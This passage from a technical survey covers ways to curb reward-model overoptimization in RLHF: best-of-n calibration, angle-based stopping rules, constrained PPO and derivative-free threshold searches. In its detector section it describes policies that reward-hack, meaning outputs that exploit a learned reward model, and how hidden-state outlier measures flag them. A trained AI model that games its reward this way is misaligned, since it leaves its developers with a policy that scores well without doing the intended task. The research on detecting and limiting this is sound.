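Khalaf and colleagues tested HedgeTune on a deliberately broken proxy and on learned ones. For the broken proxy, they generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and set the proxy equal to the true reward, except among the highest scores, where they reversed the relationship. HedgeTune located the peaks in true reward for best-of-n. Even when the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of summaries, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached around 50.

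The experiments with learned proxies used 800 prompts with 12,600 outputs each, or about 10 million true scores. This was feasible because a gold reward model supplied the scores. Noisy labels and small training sets made the rise and fall in true reward easier to see. With more training data, the true reward sometimes fell from the start. Tuned settings reached the peak wherever one existed.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, tested whether calibration on some data carries over to other data. They paired 13 learned reward models with five tasks whose answers a program can check, using public sets of 32 answers per prompt. For each of the 65 pairs, they checked on half of the task's data whether the four highest-scoring answers of each 32 were correct less often than average. If so, they chose a cap on n from that half and tested it on the other half.

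Accuracy clearly rose and then fell in only one of the 65 pairs. In that pair, the reward model Eurus-RM-7B selected answers on a programming task, and accuracy peaked at n = 2 and dropped by 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. In six pairs, all on the same programming task, the top answers were worse than average, and in three of those six, any selection made the results worse. Compared with always using n = 32, caps raised accuracy by an average of about 9 percentage points in the six pairs and less than 1 point across all 65.

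Calibration can therefore find and fix a bad proxy, but most of these proxies had no point within the tested range where they stopped helping. That range was short, since best-of-32 has a KL divergence of only about 2.5 nats, compared with the 10 nats that Gao and colleagues reached.

Gui and colleagues also prove that a flaw affecting only the top 1% of outputs can change the average true reward by at most 28% of the reward's range at n = 32, but by up to 95% at n = 300. A small pool may therefore not reveal the flaw, so they warn against extending a rising curve beyond the number of samples in the pool.

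A calibration is also specific to the setup that produced it. In another experiment, Gui and colleagues scored the same 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems with one reward model in several formats. Accuracy showed no clear decline up to n = 256 when the model received both question and answer, but when it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had dropped by 6 percentage points at n = 256. The missing question may not be the whole cause, because the chat formatting also changed, and masking the question while keeping the formatting produced no clear decline.

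### From a sampled edge to a training run

None of these calibration experiments involved training a policy. The best reason to expect the results to carry over comes from Best-of-Poisson, another selection method that Khalaf and colleagues propose. It draws one plus a Poisson-distributed number of samples and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. At the same average proxy quantile, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible, which the ideal KL-penalised policy achieves. An edge calibrated for Best-of-Poisson is therefore a close estimate of the edge for that ideal policy.

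The match holds when the proxy reward is a quantile, but developers usually train on raw scores, which a few extreme outputs can inflate. A trained policy also drifts towards outputs that the calibration sample doesn't cover. Gao and colleagues found a gap between best-of-n and reinforcement learning at equal proxy scores, which is another reason not to carry the number over unchanged.

An edge found by sampling is still a reasonable first guess for a threshold. In the worked example, the developer would take the average proxy reward of best-of-12 outputs, train the policy until it reaches that value, and evaluate it there. If the calibration curve falls from the start, the developer should probably repair the reward model before starting a training run.

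The developer could also repeat the calibration during training, using outputs from the current policy to check that the true and proxy rewards still have a positive covariance. Each repetition needs new true scores for individual outputs, whereas early stopping needs only an average true score for each checkpoint.

### A stopping rule based on the angle between rewards

The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues needs an upper limit on how much the proxy and true rewards disagree, but it uses no evaluation scores during training. To measure this disagreement, they treat each reward as a list of numbers, one for each action in each state, remove differences that cannot affect how policies rank, and take the angle between the two lists. At 0°, both rewards rank all policies the same way, and at 90° they are unrelated.

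Let θ be the largest angle that the developer thinks possible. As training changes how often the policy takes each action, the rule tracks how much proxy reward each step gains per unit of change in those frequencies. It stops when this rate falls below sin θ times the highest possible rate. If θ is 30°, for instance, training stops once a step gains less than half of the maximum. Below that rate, the step points more than 60° away from the proxy, so at least one possible true reward within 30° of the proxy would get worse. (The pseudocode in the paper has this comparison the wrong way round, but the theorem is correct.)

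Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rule prevents a decline if θ is an upper limit. In their small synthetic environments, the true reward never dropped under the rule. But the rule stops as soon as any possible true reward would fall, even if the actual one would keep rising, so it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. The losses were smaller when the angle was small.

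The rule would be hard to apply to a language model. It requires knowing how often the policy writes each possible token after each possible text, which a developer could only estimate from samples. The angle would also have to account for texts that nobody has judged. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, which brings back the work of evaluation. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

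### Detectors that read hidden states

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) look for signs of overoptimization inside the reward model. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each output into a list of numbers and is trained to keep only the information that predicts human preferences. Outputs that exploit the reward model tend to have unusual values in this compressed form.

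To measure how unusual an output is, they compare it with outputs from the model before reinforcement learning. If those have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, an output with compressed form s is at a Mahalanobis distance of

D = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)]

This distance accounts for how much ordinary outputs vary in each direction, so a small shift counts for more in a direction where they hardly vary. If the ordinary values are normally distributed, D² follows a known distribution, which the researchers use to flag any output with a distance so large that it would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The researchers propose monitoring the share of flagged outputs, called the Mahalanobis outlier probability, during training and stopping when it rises.

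Miao and colleagues tested the pattern on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. Outputs that GPT-4 identified as showing common signs of reward hacking had much larger distances than the others. Unlike evaluation, the detector needs no new true scores, so it can run on every batch. However, the researchers did not find the same pattern in a standard reward model, so a developer has to train this special kind.

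The outlier share also measures something different from the edge. An output can be unusual because it is much better than anything the starting model wrote. A policy may also produce more bad outliers while its other outputs improve enough to raise the average. The true objective could peak when 2% of outputs are outliers or when 20% are, so a developer would need evaluation scores to choose the cut-off. The detector may be more useful for deciding when to run an evaluation than for replacing one.

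### Why one stopping time cannot serve several rewards

Many developers train on a weighted sum of several proxy rewards, each with its own best value. A stopping rule only determines how far training goes along its path, so when one reward reaches its best value, another may be far past its own.

In the earlier example, the true objective is 1 − (x − 1)² − (y − 1)², where x and y are two proxy rewards that start at zero. Suppose that every 1,000 training steps raise x by 1 and y by 0.25. Then x reaches its best value of 1 after 1,000 steps, but y doesn't reach its best value, also 1, until 4,000 steps, when x is 4 and the true objective is −8. The best time to stop is after about 1,180 steps, when the true objective is 0.47. The true objective starts at −1 and has a maximum of 1, so even perfect early stopping misses about a quarter of the possible gain.

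More frequent or more accurate evaluations would not help, because no checkpoint on this path has both rewards near 1. The developer also can't tell from a decline in the evaluation score which reward caused it. A different weighting would change the path and might bring both rewards to 1 at the same time, but choosing the right one requires knowing both best values in advance. The developer needs a way to hold x at 1 while y keeps rising.

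## Holding a policy at a chosen proxy score

Constrained reinforcement learning can hold one reward steady while another rises. The developer sets a threshold for each proxy reward, and training keeps adjusting the rewards' weights until the policy's average scores meet those thresholds.

### What a search can adjust

Searching over training steps takes the least compute, because a run passes through every step anyway, but it limits the choice to the policies that one run produces.

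Another option is to set a target for the KL divergence. Many versions of PPO already adjust the strength of the KL penalty during training to keep the divergence near a target. Moskovitz and colleagues describe a rule that strengthens the penalty when the divergence is above the target and weakens it when the divergence is below. Each change is proportional to the relative gap, up to a cap. A KL target determines how far the policy moves but not in which direction, so with two rewards it doesn't determine the balance between them.

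Reward weights can change that balance, but a weight does not set a definite score. With a weight of 1 on the intent reward, a policy's intent score may keep rising for as long as training lasts, so an evaluation result depends on both the weight and the length of the run. Moskovitz and colleagues tried ten pairs of weights for ordinary PPO and chose 0.5 for METEOR and 1.0 for intent, a pair that suited runs of 128,000 steps.

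A threshold is in the same units as the proxy point, and its meaning doesn't depend on the length of the run. However, nobody can set a policy's score directly, so each proposed threshold needs an inner loop, a stretch of training that brings the policy to that score and keeps it there for the evaluation.

### From a threshold to a training signal

Many policies can have the same average scores. Moskovitz and colleagues look for the one closest to the starting model. Write vᵢ for the policy's average score on proxy reward i, θᵢ for the threshold, and KL for the divergence from the starting model. The problem is

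maximise −KL, subject to vᵢ = θᵢ for every i

Training by gradients cannot impose these conditions directly, so the method adds them to the objective. Each condition gets a weight ξᵢ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

L = −KL + Σ ξᵢ(vᵢ − θᵢ)

Training changes the policy to raise L and the multipliers to lower it. If any vᵢ differed from θᵢ, changing its multiplier could lower L without limit, so the two processes can balance only at a saddle point of L, where every vᵢ equals θᵢ.

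The slope of L with respect to ξᵢ is vᵢ − θᵢ. Lowering L by gradient steps of size η therefore gives the update

ξᵢ ← ξᵢ + η(θᵢ − vᵢ)

Suppose the intent threshold is 0.48 and η is 1. While the policy scores 0.40, each update raises the intent multiplier by 0.08. If the policy overshoots to 0.50, each update lowers the multiplier by 0.02.

When the policy's turn comes, the multipliers are fixed numbers and the terms ξᵢθᵢ are constants. What remains is ordinary reinforcement learning on a mixture of rewards. PPO works with advantages, which measure how much better a token does than the policy's average choice after the same text. Moskovitz and colleagues mix them as follows:

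A = (N − Σ wᵢ)·A_KL + Σ wᵢ·Aᵢ

Here N is the number of proxy rewards, A_KL is the advantage for staying close to the starting model, and wᵢ is the multiplier after a function maps it into a fixed range. Without that limit, noise in the scores made the multipliers unstable. With two rewards, the weight on A_KL is 1.4 when both wᵢ are 0.3, and 0 when both are 1.

Two other changes helped. Early in training, the network that predicts future reward is inaccurate, so the researchers measured vᵢ from the rewards the policy actually collected. They also used little momentum in the multiplier updates, because a multiplier with momentum stayed high for too long after the policy met its threshold.

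### Why some multipliers must turn negative

An inequality such as vᵢ ≥ θᵢ needs a multiplier that is never negative. A positive multiplier pushes the score up when it is below the threshold, and the multiplier can fall to zero once the score is above it, so that it no longer affects the score. Moskovitz and colleagues use a sigmoid function to keep the multiplier between 0 and 1.

An equality constraint also rules out scores that are too high, so training may have to push a score down. This requires a negative weight, so the paper's method uses the tanh function, which keeps the weight between −1 and 1.

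With one proxy reward and a threshold above the starting model's average, the two versions have the same ideal solution, because the objective favours staying close to the starting model and so stops the policy from going further than the threshold requires. The difference between the versions matters when rewards are correlated.

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) gives a formula for the ideal policy in a closely related problem. Applied here, the formula multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(Σ ξᵢrᵢ), where rᵢ is the output's score on reward i and ξᵢ is the weight on that reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

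Suppose the starting model's outputs have normally distributed scores x and y, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.5. The formula then shifts the average of x to ξₓ + 0.5ξᵧ and the average of y to 0.5ξₓ + ξᵧ. To reach averages of x = 1 and y = 0.2, the multipliers must be 1.2 and −0.4. If negative multipliers are not allowed, the closest policy that meets both minimums has multipliers of 1 and 0, and the average of y is 0.5, above its minimum of 0.2. The policy that matches both targets exactly has a KL divergence of 0.56 nats, compared with 0.50 for the policy that only meets the minimums.

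### Four ways to use the thresholds

Moskovitz and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with four threshold-based objectives on the same dialogue task. They set the thresholds at the joint proxy points, 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

| Method | What training maximises | Condition on each proxy reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Weighted sum of the proxy rewards, with a KL target | None | Lower evaluation scores than μ-PPO and ξ-PPO |
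| PPO-SAT | Closeness of the rewards to their thresholds | Part of the reward itself | Lower evaluation scores than μ-PPO and ξ-PPO |
| All-PPO | Weighted sum of the proxy rewards | At or below the threshold | Stayed below both thresholds; lower evaluation scores than μ-PPO and ξ-PPO |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | At or above the threshold | Reached both thresholds but kept rising on intent; second-best evaluation score |
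| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | Equal to the threshold | Approximately hit both thresholds; slightly the best at the end |

Locating the thresholds had taken ten runs, so to keep the comparison roughly even, the researchers also gave PPO and PPO-SAT ten runs each to find good fixed weights.

PPO-SAT's design may have handicapped it. The paper's formula penalises the squared gap between the threshold and the reward itself, rather than the reward's average over many replies. Each reply earns an intent reward of 0 or 1, so with a threshold of 0.48 the squared gap is 0.2704 for a matching reply and 0.2304 for any other. If training applied the formula to each reply separately, the intent term would slightly favour replies that don't match. The poor result is therefore weak evidence against aiming for a target average without multipliers.

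Intent rose under μ-PPO, as would be expected if gains in METEOR also raised intent. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that this rise may explain why μ-PPO finished slightly behind ξ-PPO.

### Testing other thresholds and longer runs

To check whether the proxy points were good thresholds, Moskovitz and colleagues ran ξ-PPO with both thresholds 10% lower and then 10% higher. With the lower thresholds (about 0.21 for METEOR and 0.43 for intent), evaluation scores rose faster at first, because the policy met the thresholds early and could then move back towards the starting model, but they levelled off at a lower value.

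The higher values, about 0.25 and 0.53, also gave worse results. The researchers report that the KL term did not restrain training, which pushed the proxies past the point where they were useful. The mixing formula allows this because a policy that stays below both thresholds drives both weights towards 1, leaving almost no weight on closeness to the starting model. The raised thresholds also lie at or just beyond the edge of the plotted region of the fitted surface, so the policy may have been unable to reach them.

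The test shows that the proxy points beat two alternatives. It does not locate the best thresholds more precisely than 10%, and because both thresholds moved together, it does not show which one mattered. The earlier comparison, in which the joint proxy points beat the separately estimated ones, also used ξ-PPO.

The researchers also trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times the usual length, with three seeds. ξ-PPO's evaluation scores were more stable. It could keep adjusting its weights, whereas PPO's were fixed at values that had been a good choice for 128,000 steps. A search within one run depends on this stability because the policy must stay usable through many changes of threshold.

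### Oscillating multipliers

A multiplier can make a policy's score overshoot the threshold. When the score is too high, the multiplier pushes it down and keeps getting stronger until the score returns to the threshold. The downward push is therefore strongest just as the score reaches the threshold, so the score falls below it and the process repeats in the other direction.

All-PPO is especially prone to this because its objective rewards the same scores that its constraints limit. In a simplified version with one reward of weight α, the score v changes at a rate of α − μ and the multiplier μ changes at a rate of v − θ. The two therefore behave like a frictionless oscillator and never settle. A KL objective adds friction because its pull towards the starting model strengthens as the policy moves away.

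Moskovitz and colleagues show an All-PPO run in which the multipliers and rewards swing widely. They warn that averaging over several runs can hide such swings, and that the problem is worse for thresholds in the middle of a reward's range. The listed settings for All-PPO include a KL penalty, which apparently was not enough to prevent the swings.

The squeezing functions can add to the delay. The paper's pseudocode scales each update to the multiplier by the function's slope. For tanh, that slope is 1 when the weight is 0 but only about 0.02 when the weight is 0.99, so a weight near its limit takes a long time to come down.

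Later experiments give mixed evidence on how much tuning multipliers need. *LACONIC* (2026) used a multiplier to keep a model's answers within a length budget, and changing its step size from 0.001 to 0.01 made little difference to the final reward. The largest step size came with a low ceiling on the multiplier, though, so the test does not show that large steps are safe without that ceiling. *AdaMame* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason in the language of the question. Reasoning accuracy was 66.4% with a multiplier that had an 80% threshold for using the right language, and 67.9% with a weight that grew on a fixed schedule.

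### Guarantees that cover only the average

Convergence guarantees often cover only the average of all the policies during training, so the final policy may still be oscillating. Moskovitz and colleagues cite one bound under which the average constraint violation shrinks like K^(−1/4) after K updates, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many updates.

An average policy is also hard to use. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that developers cannot average a large model's parameters in the way the guarantee requires. A developer could save many checkpoints and pick one at random for each reply, but would have to store and evaluate them all. The paper replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds its limit. This removes one source of oscillation, but the penalty only enforces the limit, so something else must bring the policy up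 to it.

If the policy's proxy score oscillates, a threshold search can match an evaluation result to the wrong threshold. For example, a policy whose intent score swings between 0.40 and 0.56 averages 0.48, but an evaluation at the bottom of a swing measures the policy at 0.40. The search should therefore record the proxy score at each evaluation as well as the target threshold.

Some theoretical guarantees cover the final policy itself. Latham and Moharrami use the fact that, with a KL term in the objective, each multiplier value has exactly one best policy, so the remaining task is a convex search for the multiplier. With a single multiplier, their guarantees cover the last step of that search, but they assume exact averages over prompts and outputs, which a developer can only estimate for a large language model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment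 via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) also claims that the final policy converges, for problems with several minimum requirements.

### Thresholds that no policy can reach

Some pairs of thresholds are impossible for a policy to meet. Moskovitz and colleagues give the example of a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. With such a pair, the multipliers keep growing towards their limits, and the policy can train for most of a run towards scores it cannot reach together.

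Latham and Moharrami require that some policy exceeds the threshold by some margin (Slater's condition). They suggest checking this with a policy that always picks the output with the highest estimated reward. If that policy's score, minus an allowance for estimation error, is above the threshold, the threshold is feasible. A developer could check this roughly by scoring best-of-n samples from the starting model. If best-of-16 already reaches the threshold, training has a realistic chance of reaching it too, although a failure at n = 16 would not prove the threshold impossible.

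The scores a policy can reach also depend on the model. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) set the minimum share of correct answers on school mathematics problems at 75% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 90% for 3 billion and 95% for 7 billion. The models met these minimums on the training problems, but results shifted slightly on the test problems. A similar gap is likely when a search trains on one set of prompts and evaluates on another.

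Another option is to let the threshold loosen. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) adds a slack variable u to each constraint in supervised fine-tuning, with a penalty of βu². In the simplest Lagrangian with this penalty, the best slack is the multiplier divided by 2β, so a threshold loosens as it becomes harder to meet. This would stop an impossible threshold from dominating a run, but the policy would settle somewhere other than the chosen proxy score.

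### Constrained PPO with a learned reward model

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ξ-PPO in a setting closer to practice, as a baseline for their own method. They trained Alpaca-7B against learned proxies with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters and used a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters as the true objective.

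They located the proxy point by training with PPO several times without a KL penalty and choosing the most conservative point they found. They also replaced tanh with a plain cut-off at −1 and 1, because their large batches left few updates per run, and with tanh the multipliers stayed high for too long after the policy had met the threshold.

The constraint kept the proxy reward near its threshold, but the gold reward continued to change. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to tell when overoptimization begins. They also found that training was unstable and that response length varied unpredictably.

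This is the most direct evidence against the premise that a policy's evaluation score depends only on the threshold. Dai and colleagues' analysis suggests one cause. They called a response unsupported if it contained a token that the reward model's training data made essentially impossible at that point. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported responses, but only 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones. Two policies can therefore have the same average proxy reward but different gold rewards if one produces more unsupported responses. Their method, which lowers the estimated value of unsupported tokens, reached higher gold rewards than constrained PPO.

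A less worrying explanation is that ξ-PPO had not finished training. When a policy first reaches its threshold, it may be much further from the starting model than it needs to be. Further training can bring it closer at the same proxy reward, and the gold reward will probably change as it does. In that case, a search should evaluate the policy only after the KL divergence has settled. Dai and colleagues do not separate the two explanations. Their version of constrained PPO was also a baseline with one reward and a modified multiplier, so its instability may come partly from its settings.

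### Setting thresholds in later work

Unlike a proxy point, the threshold in many later uses of constraints is a requirement the developer can simply state, such as a length limit or a minimum accuracy.

Some developers try several values. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) compared thresholds for a learned measure of harm. Looser thresholds made the model more helpful but less harmless, and the paper reports a good balance at 1.495. Repeating the final stage of training took little compute, since it ran for only 20 steps and less than an hour.

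A threshold can also move during training. *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shortens a model's reasoning while keeping its accuracy close to that of a reference model. At each step, both models answer the same batch of questions, and the threshold is the reference model's accuracy minus a tolerance, so a hard batch isn't mistaken for a loss of ability. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the threshold is 68% on a batch where the reference model gets 70% right, and 48% on a harder batch where it gets 50% right.

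*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) sets no threshold on the reward. A reference model corrects the errors in each response and leaves the rest unchanged, and the trained model learns from both the corrected version and the reward. Good responses need few corrections, so this constraint weakens as quality improves. In dialogue and code generation, the method gave higher task rewards than a KL penalty. But it relies on the reference model to recognise errors, and the task reward may itself be a flawed proxy.

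Measuring the threshold from a reference point also helps when the reward model is learned from people's comparisons. Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt fits the comparisons equally well. Latham and Moharrami point out that an absolute threshold therefore means nothing until the developer fixes the zero point. A threshold of 0.6 under one reward model could correspond to 1.6 under a retrained version that ranks every output the same way. Such a shift would not affect a required gain over the starting model's average on the same prompts.

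## Search rules that use only measured scores

Once training can hold a policy at a chosen threshold, the developer needs a rule for picking the next threshold to try. Most optimisation in machine learning uses derivatives, but the derivative is unavailable here, so the rule can use only evaluation scores.

### Why there is no derivative to follow

Write S(θ) for the evaluation score of a policy that training has brought to threshold θ, and φ for that policy's weights. By the chain rule,

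dS/dθ = (∂S/∂φ) · (dφ/dθ)

The second factor is how much the final weights would change if the threshold were slightly different. The threshold affects the weights only through the multipliers, throughout the inner loop. In the dialogue experiment of Moskovitz and colleagues, a run of 128,000 steps made about 10,000 gradient updates, and computing the derivative exactly would require backpropagating through all of them. The policy also samples its tokens at random, and a tiny change in the threshold can change one token, after which training continues on different text.

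The first factor is no easier to get. A human judge who gives a reply 7 out of 10 cannot report how that score would change with each of the model's weights. Automatic metrics such as vocabulary size count whole words, so they stay constant under very small changes to the text and then jump.

There is a shortcut for the idealised KL-penalised policy. As its penalty weakens, its average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance of the true and proxy rewards, as before, and its average proxy reward at a rate equal to the proxy's variance. Dividing the two gives

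dS/dθ = Cov(true, proxy) / Var(proxy)

This is the slope of an ordinary regression line through the current outputs. A developer could estimate it at a single threshold, but would need a true score for each output, and a real policy only approximates the ideal one. The shortcut also fails for scores that belong to a whole set of outputs, such as vocabulary size.

### Golden-section search

With one proxy reward, the developer can narrow a range of thresholds by comparing the scores of two thresholds inside it. Suppose the true objective has a single peak in the range and the higher threshold scores better. The peak cannot lie below the lower threshold, because the score would then fall from the lower threshold to the higher one, so the developer can discard everything below the lower threshold. *Fibonacci Search* proves this rule, and the proof depends on there being only one peak.

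Golden-section search places the two trials 38.2% and 61.8% of the way along the range. Each comparison leaves 61.8% of the range, and the trial still inside it is already at one of the two positions needed for the next comparison, so each further step takes only one new evaluation. For the old trial to be reusable in this way, the fraction r of the range that remains must satisfy r² = 1 − r, which gives r ≈ 0.618.

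Take an intent threshold somewhere between 0.40 and 0.50, and suppose the evaluation score is 0.70 − 20(x − 0.48)², with no noise.

| Evaluation | Threshold tried | Score | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.438 | 0.6651 | 0.400 to 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.462 | 0.6934 | 0.438 to 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.476 | 0.6997 | 0.462 to 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.485 | 0.6994 | 0.462 to 0.485 |
| 5 | 0.471 | 0.6983 | 0.471 to 0.485 |
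| 6 | 0.480 | 0.7000 | 0.476 to 0.485 |

Six evaluations allow five comparisons, and 0.618⁵ is 0.09, so the range shrinks from 0.10 to 0.009.

Kiefer (1953), in *Sequential minimax search for a maximum*, had found a slightly better arrangement, of which golden-section search is the limiting case. It spaces the trials by Fibonacci numbers and guarantees the smallest possible final range wherever the peak lies. With six evaluations, the final range is about 1/13 of the original, or 0.0077 in this example. But the developer has to fix the number of evaluations in advance. Oliver and Wilde, in *Symmetric Sequential Minimax Search for a Maximum*, point out that the last trial must be placed as close as possible to the best earlier one. Noisy scores make that comparison unreliable, because the two policies would be almost equally good.

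Golden-section search has a milder form of the same problem. In the table, the scores in the first comparison differ by 0.028, but those in each of the last three differ by less than 0.002.

If noise had reversed the first comparison, the search would have kept the range from 0.400 to 0.462 and discarded the part containing the peak. Every later trial would fall inside the remaining range, so no later score could reveal the mistake. The search would close in on 0.462, where the score is 0.693. If the final range borders an old cut, a developer can check for this mistake by evaluating one threshold on the other side of the cut.

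A wrong comparison is harmless when the peak lies between the two trials. In the third comparison, the peak lies between the trials at 0.476 and 0.485, so it stays in the range whichever trial scores higher. When both trials lie on the same side of the peak, a wrong comparison always removes the peak from the range.

Line search scales poorly to several rewards. The developer can tune one threshold, then the next, and repeat. With two thresholds, one sweep takes 12 evaluations, and it is enough if the best value of each threshold doesn't depend on the other. If the score falls with u² + v² + 1.6uv, where u and v are the distances from the best values, each sweep reduces the error to 64% of its previous value. Cutting the error to a tenth would then take six sweeps, or 72 evaluations.

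### The Nelder–Mead method

In 1965, John Nelder and Roger Mead published a method for searching over several numbers at once. For N numbers, it keeps a simplex of N + 1 trial points, so for two thresholds the simplex is a triangle. At each step, it ranks the points by score and tries to replace the worst, W, using C, the average position of the others. The method has four moves.

- **Reflection** tries the point on the opposite side of C from the worst point, R = C + (C − W).
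- **Expansion** goes twice as far in the same direction, to C + 2(R − C). The method tries it when R beats every point in the simplex.
- **Contraction** tries a point halfway between C and the worst point, C + ½(W − C), when R is no better than the second-worst point. Many versions contract towards R instead if R at least beat W.
- **Shrinkage** moves every point halfway towards the best one. It follows a contraction that fails to improve on the worst point.

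If R beats the second-worst point but not the best, the method replaces W with R. The usual multipliers are 1, 2, ½ and ½, which Moskovitz and colleagues used without tuning.

Suppose the evaluation score is 0.70 − 20(x − 0.48)² − 20(y − 0.23)², where x is the intent threshold and y the METEOR threshold. The search starts from three pairs:

| Pair (x, y) | Score |
|---|---|
| (0.42, 0.15) | 0.500 |
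| (0.44, 0.15) | 0.540 |
| (0.42, 0.18) | 0.578 |

The first pair, (0.42, 0.15), scores lowest. The average of the other two is (0.43, 0.165), so reflection gives (0.44, 0.18), which scores 0.618. That is higher than all three scores, so the method expands further in the same direction to (0.45, 0.195), which scores about 0.658 and replaces the first pair. This step took two evaluations and moved the triangle towards the peak without measuring a slope.

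In the second step, the worst pair is (0.44, 0.15). Its reflection, (0.43, 0.225), scores about 0.650, which is between the best and second-worst scores, so it replaces the worst pair. In the third step, reflection gives (0.46, 0.24), which scores 0.690, and expansion goes too far, to (0.48, 0.27), which scores 0.668. Common versions of the method keep the better of the two. The pseudocode of Moskovitz and colleagues keeps the expanded point whenever it beats the previous best score, here 0.658, so, read literally, it would discard the reflected point that scored 0.690.

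These three steps and the starting triangle use eight evaluations. According to *Nelder-Mead algorithm*, an encyclopedia article, the method typically takes one or two evaluations per step, while many other direct-search methods take N or more. A step that ends in shrinkage takes more evaluations because it moves N points, and each needs a new score.

### What is proved about Nelder–Mead

The Nelder–Mead method is popular but has few theoretical guarantees. *Convergence Properties of the Nelder–Mead Simplex Method in Low Dimensions* (Lagarias, Reeds and colleagues, 1998) studies strictly convex functions, which are bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. (Maximising a score is equivalent to minimising its negative.) The paper proves that the method reaches the lowest point when it searches over one number, but proves only limited results for two.

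A stronger theorem in two dimensions would have to exclude some bowls. Lagarias and colleagues cite a family of counterexamples by Ken McKinnon, also from 1998, in which the method converges to a point that isn't the minimum. In one, the lowest point is at (0, −½) and one corner of the starting triangle is at (0, 0). Every reflection fails and every contraction succeeds, so the corner at (0, 0) never moves while the other two close in on it. The triangle also flattens at each step, until it has almost no extent in the downhill direction.

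*Convergence of the restricted Nelder-Mead algorithm in two dimensions* (2011) later proved that the Nelder-Mead method without its expansion move always finds the minimum of a two-dimensional function that is smooth and curves upwards in every direction. *Convergence of the Nelder-Mead method* gave a general theorem on when the sequence of simplexes converges, and proved the theorem's main assumption for up to eight dimensions. Here, convergence means only that the simplex settles on some point, which may not be the minimum.

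A developer is unlikely to meet one of McKinnon's special starting triangles by accident. Noise is the more practical worry, because these theorems assume exact function values. In the worked example, suppose the evaluation of (0.42, 0.18) came out 0.05 too high, at 0.628 instead of 0.578. The reflected point, which scores 0.618, would no longer be the best, so the method would not expand. One more reflection would succeed, but the next reflection and the contraction after it would both fail. The triangle would then shrink towards (0.42, 0.18), the pair with the inflated score.

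The false score causes this damage because the method never re-evaluates its best point. Re-evaluating it before each shrinkage would catch many such errors and require only one extra evaluation each time.

### Estimating a slope from differences

Instead of ranking trial points, the developer can estimate the missing derivative from them. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proposed this in 1952 for noisy measurements. The method evaluates each threshold a little above and a little below its current value, and moves it in the direction that scores better:

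θᵢ ← θᵢ + a · [S(θ + c eᵢ) − S(θ − c eᵢ)] / (2c)

Here c is the size of the probe, a is the step size, and eᵢ means that only threshold i changes. Both a and c shrink as the search goes on, but a shrinks faster. A common choice is to make a proportional to 1/k and c proportional to 1/k^(1/3) at step k. Each step needs 2N evaluations.

James Spall's simultaneous perturbation method, from 1992, changes all the thresholds at once. It draws a random sign Δᵢ, +1 or −1, for each threshold and uses

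θᵢ ← θᵢ + a · [S(θ + cΔ) − S(θ − cΔ)] / (2cΔᵢ)

The numerator is the same for every threshold, so a step takes two evaluations whatever the number of rewards.

At (0.44, 0.18) on the invented surface, the true slopes are 1.6 for intent and 2.0 for METEOR. With c = 0.01, finite differences recover both from four evaluations. Simultaneous perturbation gives 3.6 for both thresholds if the two perturbations have the same sign. If the signs differ, it gives −0.4 for intent and 0.4 for METEOR, which would move the intent threshold the wrong way. The two cases average to exactly the true slopes. Spall showed that, under suitable conditions, these errors cancel well enough over many steps that his simultaneous perturbation method needs about as many steps as finite differences. It would then need N times fewer evaluations, which with two rewards is only half as many.

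Both methods tolerate noise better than golden-section search in one respect, because later steps can undo a bad step caused by a bad measurement, though this takes many steps. If each evaluation has an error with standard deviation 0.01, the slope estimated with a probe of c = 0.01 has an error of about 0.7, which is large compared with a slope of 1.6. A probe three times as wide cuts the error to about 0.24, but on a lopsided curve it also gives the wrong slope. Close to the peak, the slope approaches zero and almost all of the estimate is noise.

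The developer also has to choose the step size a without knowing how sharply the score curves. With slopes near 2, a = 0.005 moves a threshold by 0.01, while a = 0.1 would move it by 0.2, far outside the range that the policy in the dialogue experiment could reach.

### Fitting a model to the scores

Bayesian optimisation, which is commonly traced to Harold Kushner's work in 1964, uses all of the search's scores together. It starts with a statistical guess about the score at every threshold and revises that guess after each evaluation. The guess is usually a Gaussian process, which gives each threshold an expected score and a standard deviation, and each pair of thresholds a correlation that weakens as they get farther apart.

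After a single evaluation, the arithmetic is simple. Let m be the expected score beforehand and v its variance, both the same at every threshold, and let s² be the variance of the evaluation noise. If one threshold scores y, the new estimate at a threshold whose correlation with it is ρ is

m + ρ · v/(v + s²) · (y − m)

with variance v · [1 − ρ² · v/(v + s²)].

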